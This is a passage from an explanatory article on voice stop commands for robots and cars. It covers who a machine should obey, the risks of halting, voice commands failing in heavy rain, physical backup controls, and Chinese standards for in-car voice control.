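A machine that is hurting somebody should not obey only its owner. A researcher told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a person's foot at his company, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. A child at an exhibition is not an enrolled user. If a robot checked voices before stopping and made errors at the rates Apple measured for "Hey Siri", it would ignore about 97% of strangers and about one in 19 of its owner's attempts to stop it.

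Factory machines commonly have a red stop button that anyone can press. A spoken equivalent would accept "stop" from any voice, in several languages, without a wake word. False alarms would be frequent, since people and television characters say "stop" to one another, and a prankster could keep halting a delivery robot. For most slow ground robots, an unnecessary stop does much less harm than a missed one.

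Stopping is not always safe, though. A car that brakes hard on a motorway can cause a crash, and a care robot that lets go may drop the person it is lifting. Burbano and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon in which a police drone obeys a sign with a reboot command and falls to the ground. A "stop" command should therefore put the machine in the safest state it can reach, which for a drone might mean hovering or landing. Only the owner or operator should be able to restart it. Otherwise, a stranger could halt a robot and then give it new orders.

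Voice commands can also fail when people most need them. In 2026 a ride-hailing driver on the Chinese island of Hainan repeatedly told the car to close its sunroof in heavy rain. The passengers got soaked before the driver closed it by hand. An engineer told Huang that rain, wind and road noise can drown out a voice, that water can affect microphones in the roof, and that the network connection may be unstable in bad weather.

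A spoken stop command therefore needs a physical backup that does not depend on the same software. A button combination on Unitree's remote control interrupts the voice assistant, but a bystander does not have the remote, and the humanoid that Qu took over no longer responded to its controller. A button on the robot's body that cut power to the motors would still work after a hacker had taken over the software, but it would be safe only if the robot could lose power without falling on somebody.

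### What the rules require

About 85% of new cars in China had voice control in 2025. The country's mandatory standards cover the physical controls in cars but not how well voice control works. Voice systems have only recommended national standards, according to Bai's (2026) opinion column in the Beijing News, *小螺号｜车载语音系统智能化，不该“听不懂人话”*.

A draft mandatory standard published in February 2026 would require physical versions of 19 controls, which Huang says include gear selection, lights and warnings, wipers and demisting, emergency window controls and emergency safety devices. A driver could use these to override a voice assistant that misheard or did not respond. The standard does not address whose voice the car should obey, so it would have little effect on a command spoken from the pavement.

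Bai argues that the looser rules for voice were meant to give companies room to improve the technology. Instead, some carmakers meet the hardware requirements and see little reason to spend money making voice control work in noise or in an emergency.
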